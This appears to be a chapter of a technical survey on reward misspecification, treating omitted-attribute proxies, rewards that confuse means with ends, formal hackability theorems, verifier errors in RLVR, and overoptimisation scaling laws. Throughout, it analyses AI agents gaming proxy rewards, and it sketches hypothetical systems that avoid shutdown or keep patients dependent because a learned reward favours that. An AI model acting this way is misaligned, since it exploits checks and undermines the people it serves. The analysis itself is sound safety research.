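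Compactness leads to the loss because it limits the proxy utility of acceptable states, meaning those with utility of at least *u*. A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, so some acceptable state has the highest proxy utility among them. From that state, the robot can still take a little from the omitted attribute and add to a rewarded one, as long as the lower bound allows it. The result has a higher proxy utility than any acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable. A robot that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum eventually exceeds the highest proxy utility of any acceptable state, and every state it reaches after that is unacceptable.

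Compactness tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources than the last. It fails when attributes trade at a fixed rate. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *y* replaces one unit of *x* but adds twice as much utility, so optimising the proxy never lowers utility. If the proxy were *x* instead, utility would fall from the first trade. Without compactness, then, some incomplete proxies are safe, but not necessarily all.

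Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened with every other pair of attributes. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes and no attribute can fall below 0, the system ends with about 7.07 of each rewarded attribute and none of the other two. Utility is then about 14.1, compared with 20 if all four attributes were at 5.

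### What the theorem leaves out

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the theorem predicts a loss only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. If the world starts with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty, the robot raises utility from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the robot still drains beauty, but compactness no longer holds.

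Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot reach the best outcome. Actual Balance holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than doing nothing. The world that starts with 3 of each attribute satisfies Actual Balance, since no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but the world that starts with 2 of each does not.

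Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove, because the robot is already known to drain the omitted attributes. Its advantage is that people can judge whether it holds in a particular case, for example by asking whether a university department that published only insignificant papers would be worse than the present one, however many it published. Neither condition indicates how soon the harm arrives, since the results concern only where optimisation ends.

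Neth also objects that the model covers only "subset proxies", which ignore some attributes completely. A proxy can instead respond to every attribute but combine them in too simple a way. If utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights, a designer might use x + y. This can do much less damage than ignoring an attribute. Suppose utility is x + 3y under the same constraint of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has a utility of 14.04. A robot that maximises x + y reaches 13.29, while one that maximises *x* alone reaches 4.25. So the theorem does not show that every simplified proxy depletes what people care about, although Cross and colleagues prove that even a proxy that responds to every attribute can be catastrophic. Neth still considers subset proxies worth studying, since people often omit an attribute because they cannot measure it.

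### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies and a combination of them. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If the proxy is the person's own utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels, it equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so raising the proxy also raises true utility. In the first example, the robot would raise happiness to 3.58 and stop, giving the person a utility of 6.58. It is hard to prevent a robot from affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to do this by penalising changes to the world as a whole.

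The other remedy is to let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before the person can react. In the worst case, the person's best choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes resources from omitted attributes only to use them for rewarded ones.

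The person then has to choose which attributes to reward. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy rewards the J most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises utility, at least for small changes. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, for instance, beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness. Switching the proxy to beauty makes the robot move resources back, and utility rises from 6 towards 6.64. If the person then reacts too slowly, the robot goes past the best point and drains happiness instead, so the guarantee also requires a limit on how fast the robot changes the world.

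With more attributes, this procedure can stall before it reaches the best state, because improvement is no longer guaranteed once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Combining the remedies solves this. In each round, the person rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Resources therefore move from where they do least good to where they do most, and the process converges to the best feasible state. The proof assumes that U is concave and C is convex, so the process cannot get stuck at a state that is best only among its neighbours.

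Neth objects that the person would need to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, but people usually use a proxy because these things are hard to measure. A less demanding rule is to optimise a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. People then need to know only whether utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell when harm is delayed or has other causes, and the rule fails if the robot can resist being switched off.

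### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. The boat that circled for power-ups and the simulated bicycle that rode in circles both earned reward for progress, which their designers valued only as a means of reaching a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call such steps instrumental goals and contrast them with terminal goals, which people want for their own sake. In their example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, it should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

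To define the error, they separate the reward of a state from its value. The reward *r*(s) is what the person gets from being in the state, and the value also includes what is likely to follow. They score a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. If r\* is the highest possible average, the value V\*(s) is the expected sum of *r* − r\* over all steps from *s* onwards under the optimal policy, with a discount factor that approaches 1. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some positive *c*, some constant *k* and some β above 0 and at most 1,

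c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*.

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy treats value as if it were reward. The constants *c* and *k* allow for differences in scale and offset, which are harmless here.

### Three states

The paper's main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains there. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state.

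The best policy always moves. If ε = 0.1 and M = 20, a full circuit takes 12 steps on average, with ten in the common state and one in each of the others. The average reward is (20 − 1)/12, or about 1.58, which matches the general formula ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, so its average reward is −1.

The table compares three rewards that an agent might maximise and sets the value of the common state to 0. The other values follow from taking the best policy one step at a time. The terminal goal is worth 20 − 1.58 = 18.42, because the agent collects 20 and then returns to the common state. The instrumental goal is worth 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 less than the terminal goal, or 15.83.

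| | Intended reward | Value (β = 1) | Mixture (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 15.83 | 2.37 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.42 | 19.68 |
| Average if the agent always moves | 1.58 | 2.85 | 1.84 |
| Average if it stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 15.83 | 2.37 |

An agent that maximises value as if it were reward stays at the instrumental goal, which gives the lowest possible intended reward. An agent that maximises the mixture also stays there, although the mixture rewards the terminal goal far more than anything else. The agent can collect 2.37 at every step by staying, but can collect the terminal goal's 19.68 only about once in 12 steps.

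With these numbers, the optimal policy switches from the best to the worst when β passes about 0.17. If ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, it switches at about 0.011. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough. Geometrically, the available policies form a thin triangle when ε is small, so a slight change in the reward's direction is enough to change which corner is optimal.

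Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but harmlessly, because the extra reward for staying in a promising state approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Under a conflated reward, the agent receives the reward again at every step it stays there.

### How comparisons of behaviour produce the error

Designers who write a reward by hand may add payments for progress to speed up learning, but Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with rewards learned from human choices. The common model in RLHF, applied to short clips of behaviour, sets the probability of choosing clip A over clip B at

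σ(total r̂ in A − total r̂ in B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) find this implausible in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Someone whose only goal in chess is to win will still prefer a clip in which their side captures the opponent's queen, because they expect the capture to lead to a win. Marklund and Van Roy propose that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected before the final state plus the value they expect from the final state onwards.

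Suppose people choose this way, but developers fit the common model. Two clips of a single step in the three-state example both start in the common state. The agent stays there in one clip and reaches the instrumental goal in the other. The starting state's reward cancels out, so the choice depends on the difference in value of 15.83, and the person almost always chooses the clip that reaches the instrumental goal. Someone who considered only the rewards of the states shown would choose it about 27 per cent of the time. The common model has no term for expectations, so it attributes the whole preference to reward and gives the instrumental goal a reward 15.83 higher than the common state's.

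Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general when every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. The fitted reward then equals the person's value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example, a policy that is optimal under this learned reward earns −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.1 that threshold is about 1.12, so the agent can get stuck even when the terminal goal is not worth much.

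The people in this theorem know the true reward and the value of each state under the best policy. Their choices are noisy, but only in the way that the logistic formula σ describes. The error therefore comes from a model that leaves out their foresight, not from their ignorance or bias, and more data of the same kind would not correct it. If their expectations were wrong, the learned reward would reproduce those mistakes too.

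The exact result covers only single-step clips. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mix of reward and value, and they argue that this would also cause severe misalignment because even slight conflation of the two can be enough. But real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of the two functions, and the theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example. The researchers suggest that other environments are vulnerable when the states with high reward are hard to revisit and some states with high value but poor reward are easy to revisit.

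Video games provide some evidence of this. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* one agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward, so the game has both features.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A reward learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts would probably favour the short periods because they are a sign of progress. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so a policy that maximises this reward might never ask the patient to resist for longer than a minute. Similarly,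 if people want a system to shut down and reward it for steps towards doing so, it may earn more reward by repeating those steps and never shutting down.

### Learning reward and value separately

The provider of such a therapist could correct this fault once someone noticed it, but the system might then end up pursuing another instrumental goal. Marklund and Van Roy propose a more general remedy, which is to fit a reward function *r* and a value function V to people's choices and train the agent only on *r*. Their model allows for people's beliefs about what will happen next, while Lang and Forré's allows for mistakes about what happened in a clip.

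In their example, a robot in a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. The person prefers a clip in which the robot heads left, because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, close to the treasure. The left side is actually a dead end. A learner that assumes the person knows the environment can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. If the learner instead fits V separately, it can attribute the mistake to V and still infer the correct reward.

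This separation provably works under two assumptions. First, some reward function must express the person's preferences over complete futures. Second, the person must compare clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent, though possibly wrong, picture of the environment and the agent's behaviour. Any pair of functions that reproduces all the person's preferences between clips then contains a reward that ranks complete futures correctly. The method also works if people ignore what happens after a clip, since V can be zero everywhere.

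The learner needs suitable comparisons as well as the right model. Suppose two clips start in the common state and end at the instrumental goal two steps later. In one, the agent waits in the common state before moving, and in the other it moves at once and then stays at the instrumental goal. Both end in the same state, so V cancels out, and the difference in score is the 1 unit of reward lost by arriving early. The person prefers the clip with the wait about 73 per cent of the time, which shows that the instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself. Single-step clips from the same state never isolate reward in this way. In simulations, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the reward efficiently even when the simulated person had false beliefs about the environment. But Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in an environment like the three-state example a small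 remaining error could make the agent stop at the instrumental goal.

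## When a proxy is safe to improve: hackability

The results on omitted goals and rewarded means mostly describe where optimisation ends. Training often stops long before that, and nobody knows in advance which policies it will pass through. A designer therefore wants to know whether any gain in proxy return could lower the intended return at any stage of training. Skalse and colleagues based the first formal definition of reward hacking on this question.

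They assume nothing about the route training takes, because reinforcement learning often settles on a mediocre policy and then jumps to a very different one. In one widely used simulation, a running robot learned to cartwheel when optimisation improved, and the new gait scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

### Policies that two rewards rank in opposite orders

Take an environment, a set of policies Π, and two reward functions whose returns are J₁ and J₂. The rewards are hackable if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

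J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If Π contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. One reward may still separate two policies that the other ties.

Some unhackable pairs are easy to find. Equivalent rewards never conflict, because they rank all policies alike. A reward that gives every policy in Π the same return, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, cannot conflict with any other reward either, but it is useless for training. They wanted to know whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

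Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A plan is a list of rooms to clean, and its return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. The owner cares equally about all three, so the intended reward is [1, 1, 1]. The table compares two proxies that leave rooms out.

| Rooms cleaned | Intended [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
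| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner prefers the latter. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable over these eight plans. A plan that beats another on this proxy does so by at least 1, and the kitchen can add at most 1 to the other plan's intended return, so the two plans may tie on intended return but their order cannot reverse.

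A proxy can also value every room equally. If the intended reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, because any two rooms together are worth more than any one alone. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a designer can leave details out if all of them together matter less than any one detail that stays in. This works if the rewarded rooms are equally valuable, but not in general. Suppose the attic is worth 2, the bedroom 3 and the kitchen 1.5, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. The rule allows this because the kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. Yet the proxy ranks the bedroom (3) above the attic and kitchen together (2), although their intended returns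 are 3 and 3.5. Leaving rooms out is safe only if they can never outweigh a difference between two plans, and the only general test is to compare every pair of plans.

### Why randomising makes almost every proxy hackable

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only while the robot follows fixed plans. Suppose one robot tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, while another always cleans the kitchen. The coin-tossing robot averages 0.5 under both rewards. The kitchen robot gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the intended reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders. Lowering the kitchen's value doesn't help. If it were worth only 0.1, a robot that cleaned the attic one day in twenty would average 0.05 under both rewards, and would still score higher under the proxy than the more useful kitchen robot.

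Replacing a graded score with a pass mark causes the same problem. Suppose three places have intended rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the proxy gives 1 for the first two and 0 for the third. The proxy never reverses the order of two places. But under the intended reward, an agent that goes to the best or the worst place with equal probability averages 0.65, while one that always goes to the middle place gets 0.6. Under the proxy, they get 0.5 and 1, so switching from the first agent to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended one.

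Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial there, they rank all its policies identically.

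The proof depends on the return being linear in the occupancy measure. If each policy is a point and each reward a direction, the policies with equal return under one reward lie on a flat surface perpendicular to that direction. Each of the two rewards has such a surface through any given policy in the open region. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and divide the space into four wedges. In one wedge, the return is higher under the first reward and lower under the second. The open region extends in every direction around the original policy, so it includes a policy in that wedge, and the two policies form a hackable pair.

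Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same surfaces of equal return. Their returns must also increase in the same direction, or any step that raised one would lower the other. Because the returns are linear, these surfaces are parallel everywhere, so two rewards that give the same ranking of policies in one small region give the same ranking of all policies.

Such a step is easy to find for the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time, then becomes 0.1 more likely to clean the attic and 0.2 less likely to clean the kitchen. Its return under the proxy [1, 1, 0] rises by 0.1, and its intended return falls by 0.1.

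Training changes a policy's action probabilities, which differ from its visit frequencies, so the proof has to connect the two. An agent in a hallway that tosses one coin and then always goes left or always goes right behaves very differently from one that tosses a coin at every step. Skalse and colleagues show that an open region of action probabilities still corresponds to an open region of occupancy measures. This holds because, if a policy visits every state, you can recover its action probabilities from its visit frequencies by division, so different policies have different frequencies.

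Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove the same theorem by comparing the directions in which two returns increase fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. If they are the same throughout the region, the two returns must rank all policies alike. This version also covers an agent that has the right reward but plans with a wrong model of the environment's dynamics. The returns under the agent's model and in the real environment will then almost always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

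### Looking only at good or nearly deterministic policies

The theorem also applies to two restricted sets of policies, which Skalse and colleagues consider because the conflicting pairs might otherwise be policies that no competent learner would produce. The first set contains only policies whose return is within ε of the best. The second contains only policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, where δ is below 1. Both sets still contain an open region, as the theorem requires.

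For example, one cleaning robot might always clean the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen. Another might clean all three rooms on 95 per cent of days and skip the attic on the rest.

| Robot | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Intended [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Always attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| All three rooms, but skips the attic 5 per cent of the time | 1.95 | 2.95 |

Both robots are within 0.05 of the highest possible proxy return, and both follow a single plan at least 95 per cent of the time, but the proxy still ranks the worse robot higher. Tightening these limits would not prevent this, because a linear function has the same slope at every scale.

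### How to state the theorem

On the set of all policies, then, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. The paper's abstract shortens this condition to "one of them is constant", which leaves out equivalent rewards. For example, a proxy equal to twice the intended reward is unhackable even when it is not constant.

Some later papers repeat the short version. For example, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) states that a proxy is unhackable if and only if one of the two rewards is constant, and concludes that every non-trivial proxy has exploits. The doubled reward is a counterexample, as is the proxy [1, 1, 0] when the robot has only its eight fixed plans. The mistake does not affect the paper's detector, which does not use the theorem.

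*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an unhackable proxy as a multiple of the true reward. This is closer, but still too narrow, because potential shaping also preserves the ranking. For example, the vacuum robot's repaired proxy is equivalent to the reward for a clean floor but is not a multiple of it.

### Finite sets of policies

A designer has a wider choice of unhackable proxies if the agent can be restricted to a finite set of policies. The set of all deterministic policies is finite, since the environments in question have finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it.

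We can find an unhackable reward that is not equivalent to the original by gradually turning the original reward until it points in the opposite direction. By the end, every strict preference has reversed. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before the preference between them reverses. If we stop at the first tie, the new reward no longer distinguishes two policies that the original did, but it has not reversed any preference, so it is unhackable and not equivalent to the original.

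The argument fails if the first tie makes all the policies equal. Skalse and colleagues assumed that two policies with different occupancy measures were enough to prevent this, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that they are not. With only two policies, A and B, a reward can rank A first, rank B first or tie them, and the tie is trivial. The same problem arises when all the occupancy measures lie on a single line, because a reward that ties any two distinct measures then ties them all. The corrected theorem requires three policies whose occupancy measures do not lie on one line. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the correction minor, since most policy sets meet this condition.

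The theorem guarantees that an unhackable alternative exists, but not that it is easier to write or measure than the intended reward. There is no similar guarantee for wrong models of the environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same strict order. All models are therefore equivalent on that task, and none can rank two policies equally when the true model ranks them differently.

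### Simplifications

Designers usually think of a proxy as a simpler version of what they want, and Skalse and colleagues define this idea too. A reward is a simplification of another if it ties at least one pair of policies that the other ranks differently, keeps all the other's ties, and never reverses the other's ranking of two policies. This condition is stricter than unhackability. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it assigns different rewards to cleaning the attic and cleaning the kitchen, which the owner values equally. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2], which has no ties to preserve.

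Each tie in the intended reward fixes a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which the return may not change. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when at least two independent directions remain in which the policies differ. If only one remains, the designer can scale or reverse the reward but cannot make more policies tie without making all of them tie. If the intended reward has no ties, a simplification exists unless the policies all lie on one line.

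Even then, the designer cannot choose freely which policies to merge. Skalse and colleagues use an environment with two states and two actions, which can be pictured as two rooms. At each step, the agent chooses which room to be in next. It starts in either room with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go left, always go right, stay put, or switch rooms. Calculating their occupancy measures shows that under every reward,

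J(left) + J(right) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(switch).

Four policies have 24 strict orderings, but only 12 are compatible with this equation. For example, no reward can rank both left and right above both stay and switch, because the equation's left-hand side would then exceed its right-hand side. Suppose the intended reward ranks the policies left, stay, right, switch, from worst to best. The table shows what happens when a designer tries to tie two adjacent policies.

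| Reward | Left | Stay | Right | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ties the worst two | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ties the best two | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ties the middle two | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Tying the two worst policies or the two best gives a simplification. Tying stay and right does not, because the equation then makes the return of left the average of the returns of stay and switch, so left cannot be the worst policy unless all four tie. In the table, switch falls from best to worst. If any three policies tie, the fourth must tie too.

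The cleaning robot has a similar restriction. An owner might not care whether the attic is clean as long as the other two rooms are. To express this, the reward for the attic has to be 0, but then the attic does not count when the other rooms are dirty either.

Skalse and colleagues compare simplification with quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from the options that score best on the proxy. A simplification that ignores differences among the best policies has a similar effect. But a simplification can also ignore differences among policies in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking, so it does not assume that the agent can already find the best ones.

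### What the definition leaves out

Unhackability guarantees that a gain in proxy return never lowers the intended return, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. A robot that maximises [1, 1, 0] may never clean the kitchen, and may even stop cleaning a kitchen it used to clean, since this leaves the proxy return unchanged. A hackable proxy can also lead to a good result. The vacuum robot's proxy with a penalty of 2 for dumping is hackable because it ranks two poor policies in the wrong order, yet the policy that maximises it is the one the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues likewise note that ε-value alignment neither implies unhackability nor follows from it.

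Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy return and a high intended return. The existence of this policy alongside an ordinary dishwashing policy makes the proxy hackable, even though no training run is likely to find it and then switch to washing dishes. Limiting the definition to policy changes that raise the proxy return makes no difference, because switching between the policies in any hackable pair raises the proxy return in one direction. They worry more about simple policies with a low proxy return and a high intended return. Training might reach one early and give people confidence in the proxy, and further optimisation might then make things worse.

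The definition also ignores how likely training is to find a conflicting pair of policies. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt optimised hand-made flawed proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues suggested weighting each pair by the chance that training encounters it, but this required a model of training that nobody had.

The definition also ignores the size of the harm. A reversal that lowers the intended return by a thousandth of a point counts the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues propose ignoring pairs of policies whose intended returns differ by no more than some ε. Bhamidipaty and colleagues apply a similar idea to wrong models of the environment, counting a reversal only if the difference in return exceeds ε both in the model and in the real environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state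 are off by at most 0.01 in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute errors. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two differences in a reversal cannot both exceed about 0.83, when the highest possible return is 10. At 0.99, the limit is about 50 out of 100. Small errors can therefore matter much more when the agent plans far ahead.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that the definition does not identify which rewards are reasonable proxies. The negative of the intended reward is hackable, but they would not call optimising it reward hacking, because nobody would choose it as a proxy. They also consider unhackability "clearly too restrictive", and instead require a proxy to correlate with the intended reward under a base policy.

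Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will almost always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. This follows from the theorem if the agent can randomise. They add that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" and recommend testing the resulting policies before use. The advice to test is sound, but the claim about safety goes further than the theorem because, as they say themselves, hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. They also wrote in 2022 that careful developers had usually avoided hacking.

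### When training reaches a hackable pair

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) examine when training actually produces a conflicting pair. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a language model on tasks where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer, for example by running tests on code. Let *p* be the probability that the checker accepts an answer and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The proxy return is *p*. Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, so the intended return is p(1 − q).

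They model training as a smooth movement in the direction that raises *p* fastest. They then prove that training passes through two policies that show the proxy to be hackable if and only if, at some moment,

p · (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) · (growth rate of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers. Suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 20 per cent, correct accepted answers still increase from 45 to 48 per cent of all answers, so a growing share of wrong answers doesn't by itself make the policies before and after a hackable pair. If that share rises to 30 per cent instead, correct accepted answers fall to 42 per cent, and the two policies do form a hackable pair.

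Developers cannot check this condition from the training data alone, because the checker gives the same rewards whichever accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues show that people can get the missing information by auditing some of the accepted answers. In their experiment with a language model, correctness fell as the checker's reward rose, and a correction based on audits reversed the decline.

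*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to repair a proxy without trying to make it unhackable. The paper calls a proxy misspecified only if its optimal policy earns less than the best possible intended return, so the vacuum robot's proxy with the penalty of 2 is not misspecified. The method collects feedback on whether the behaviour the proxy produces is better than that of a reference policy, then learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high.

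In simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood glucose management, new policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance. But in the glucose simulation, when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward, the policies scored higher on the repaired reward but did worse for the patient.

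## Bounds on the loss from optimising a learned reward

Almost every proxy is hackable once a policy can randomise, yet developers routinely train on learned proxies, often with good results. They need to know how far they can optimise a proxy before the intended return falls, and how far it could fall. Discussions usually start from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

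Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can fail. In the regressional variant, a score equals quality plus noise, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. In the extremal variant, the score tracks quality in the ordinary range but not far outside it. Longer answers may be better up to a page, but not at ten pages. In the causal variant, score and quality share a cause, so raising one directly does not change the other. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In the adversarial variant, another agent exploits the measure, as people in colonial India supposedly did when they bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

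Regressional effects alone need not make anything worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where quality X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed. An answer with proxy score x̂ then has an expected quality of

E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so the score overstates the improvement. Quality would fall only with another mechanism or a different kind of noise.

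### Over-optimisation curves

To measure how far the intended reward falls, researchers have to score many policies by it, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

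They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. Best-of-*n* peaks at d = α/(2β), and its formula is back at the starting reward at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at the starting reward about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from runs with *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to fit runs with *n* up to 60,000.

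Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold reward fell. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training and peaked at almost the same divergence as smaller ones. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the curves leave out any difference between its scores and what people want.

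Researchers have since found similar curves in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a model trained to satisfy lists of medical criteria peaked at 31.2 per cent at about step 240, then declined while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent.

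The fall can also come very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy dropped from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its KL divergence was still below 0.01. That test had only 84 cases, but by the end of training the model had lost 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320. Its answers also had more citations and legal jargon by then. So a small divergence does not guarantee that a policy is still on the rising part of the curve.

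How much optimisation a reward model can support depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K and M comparisons, the average gain is at most roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)}),

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Both limits come from the same fact, which is that the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average. A divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, and M comparisons give information about at most 2M. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). Extra data therefore brings a slow return: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40 per cent. In their experiments, which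 used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the peak reward followed √log M closely, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models.

### The angle between two rewards
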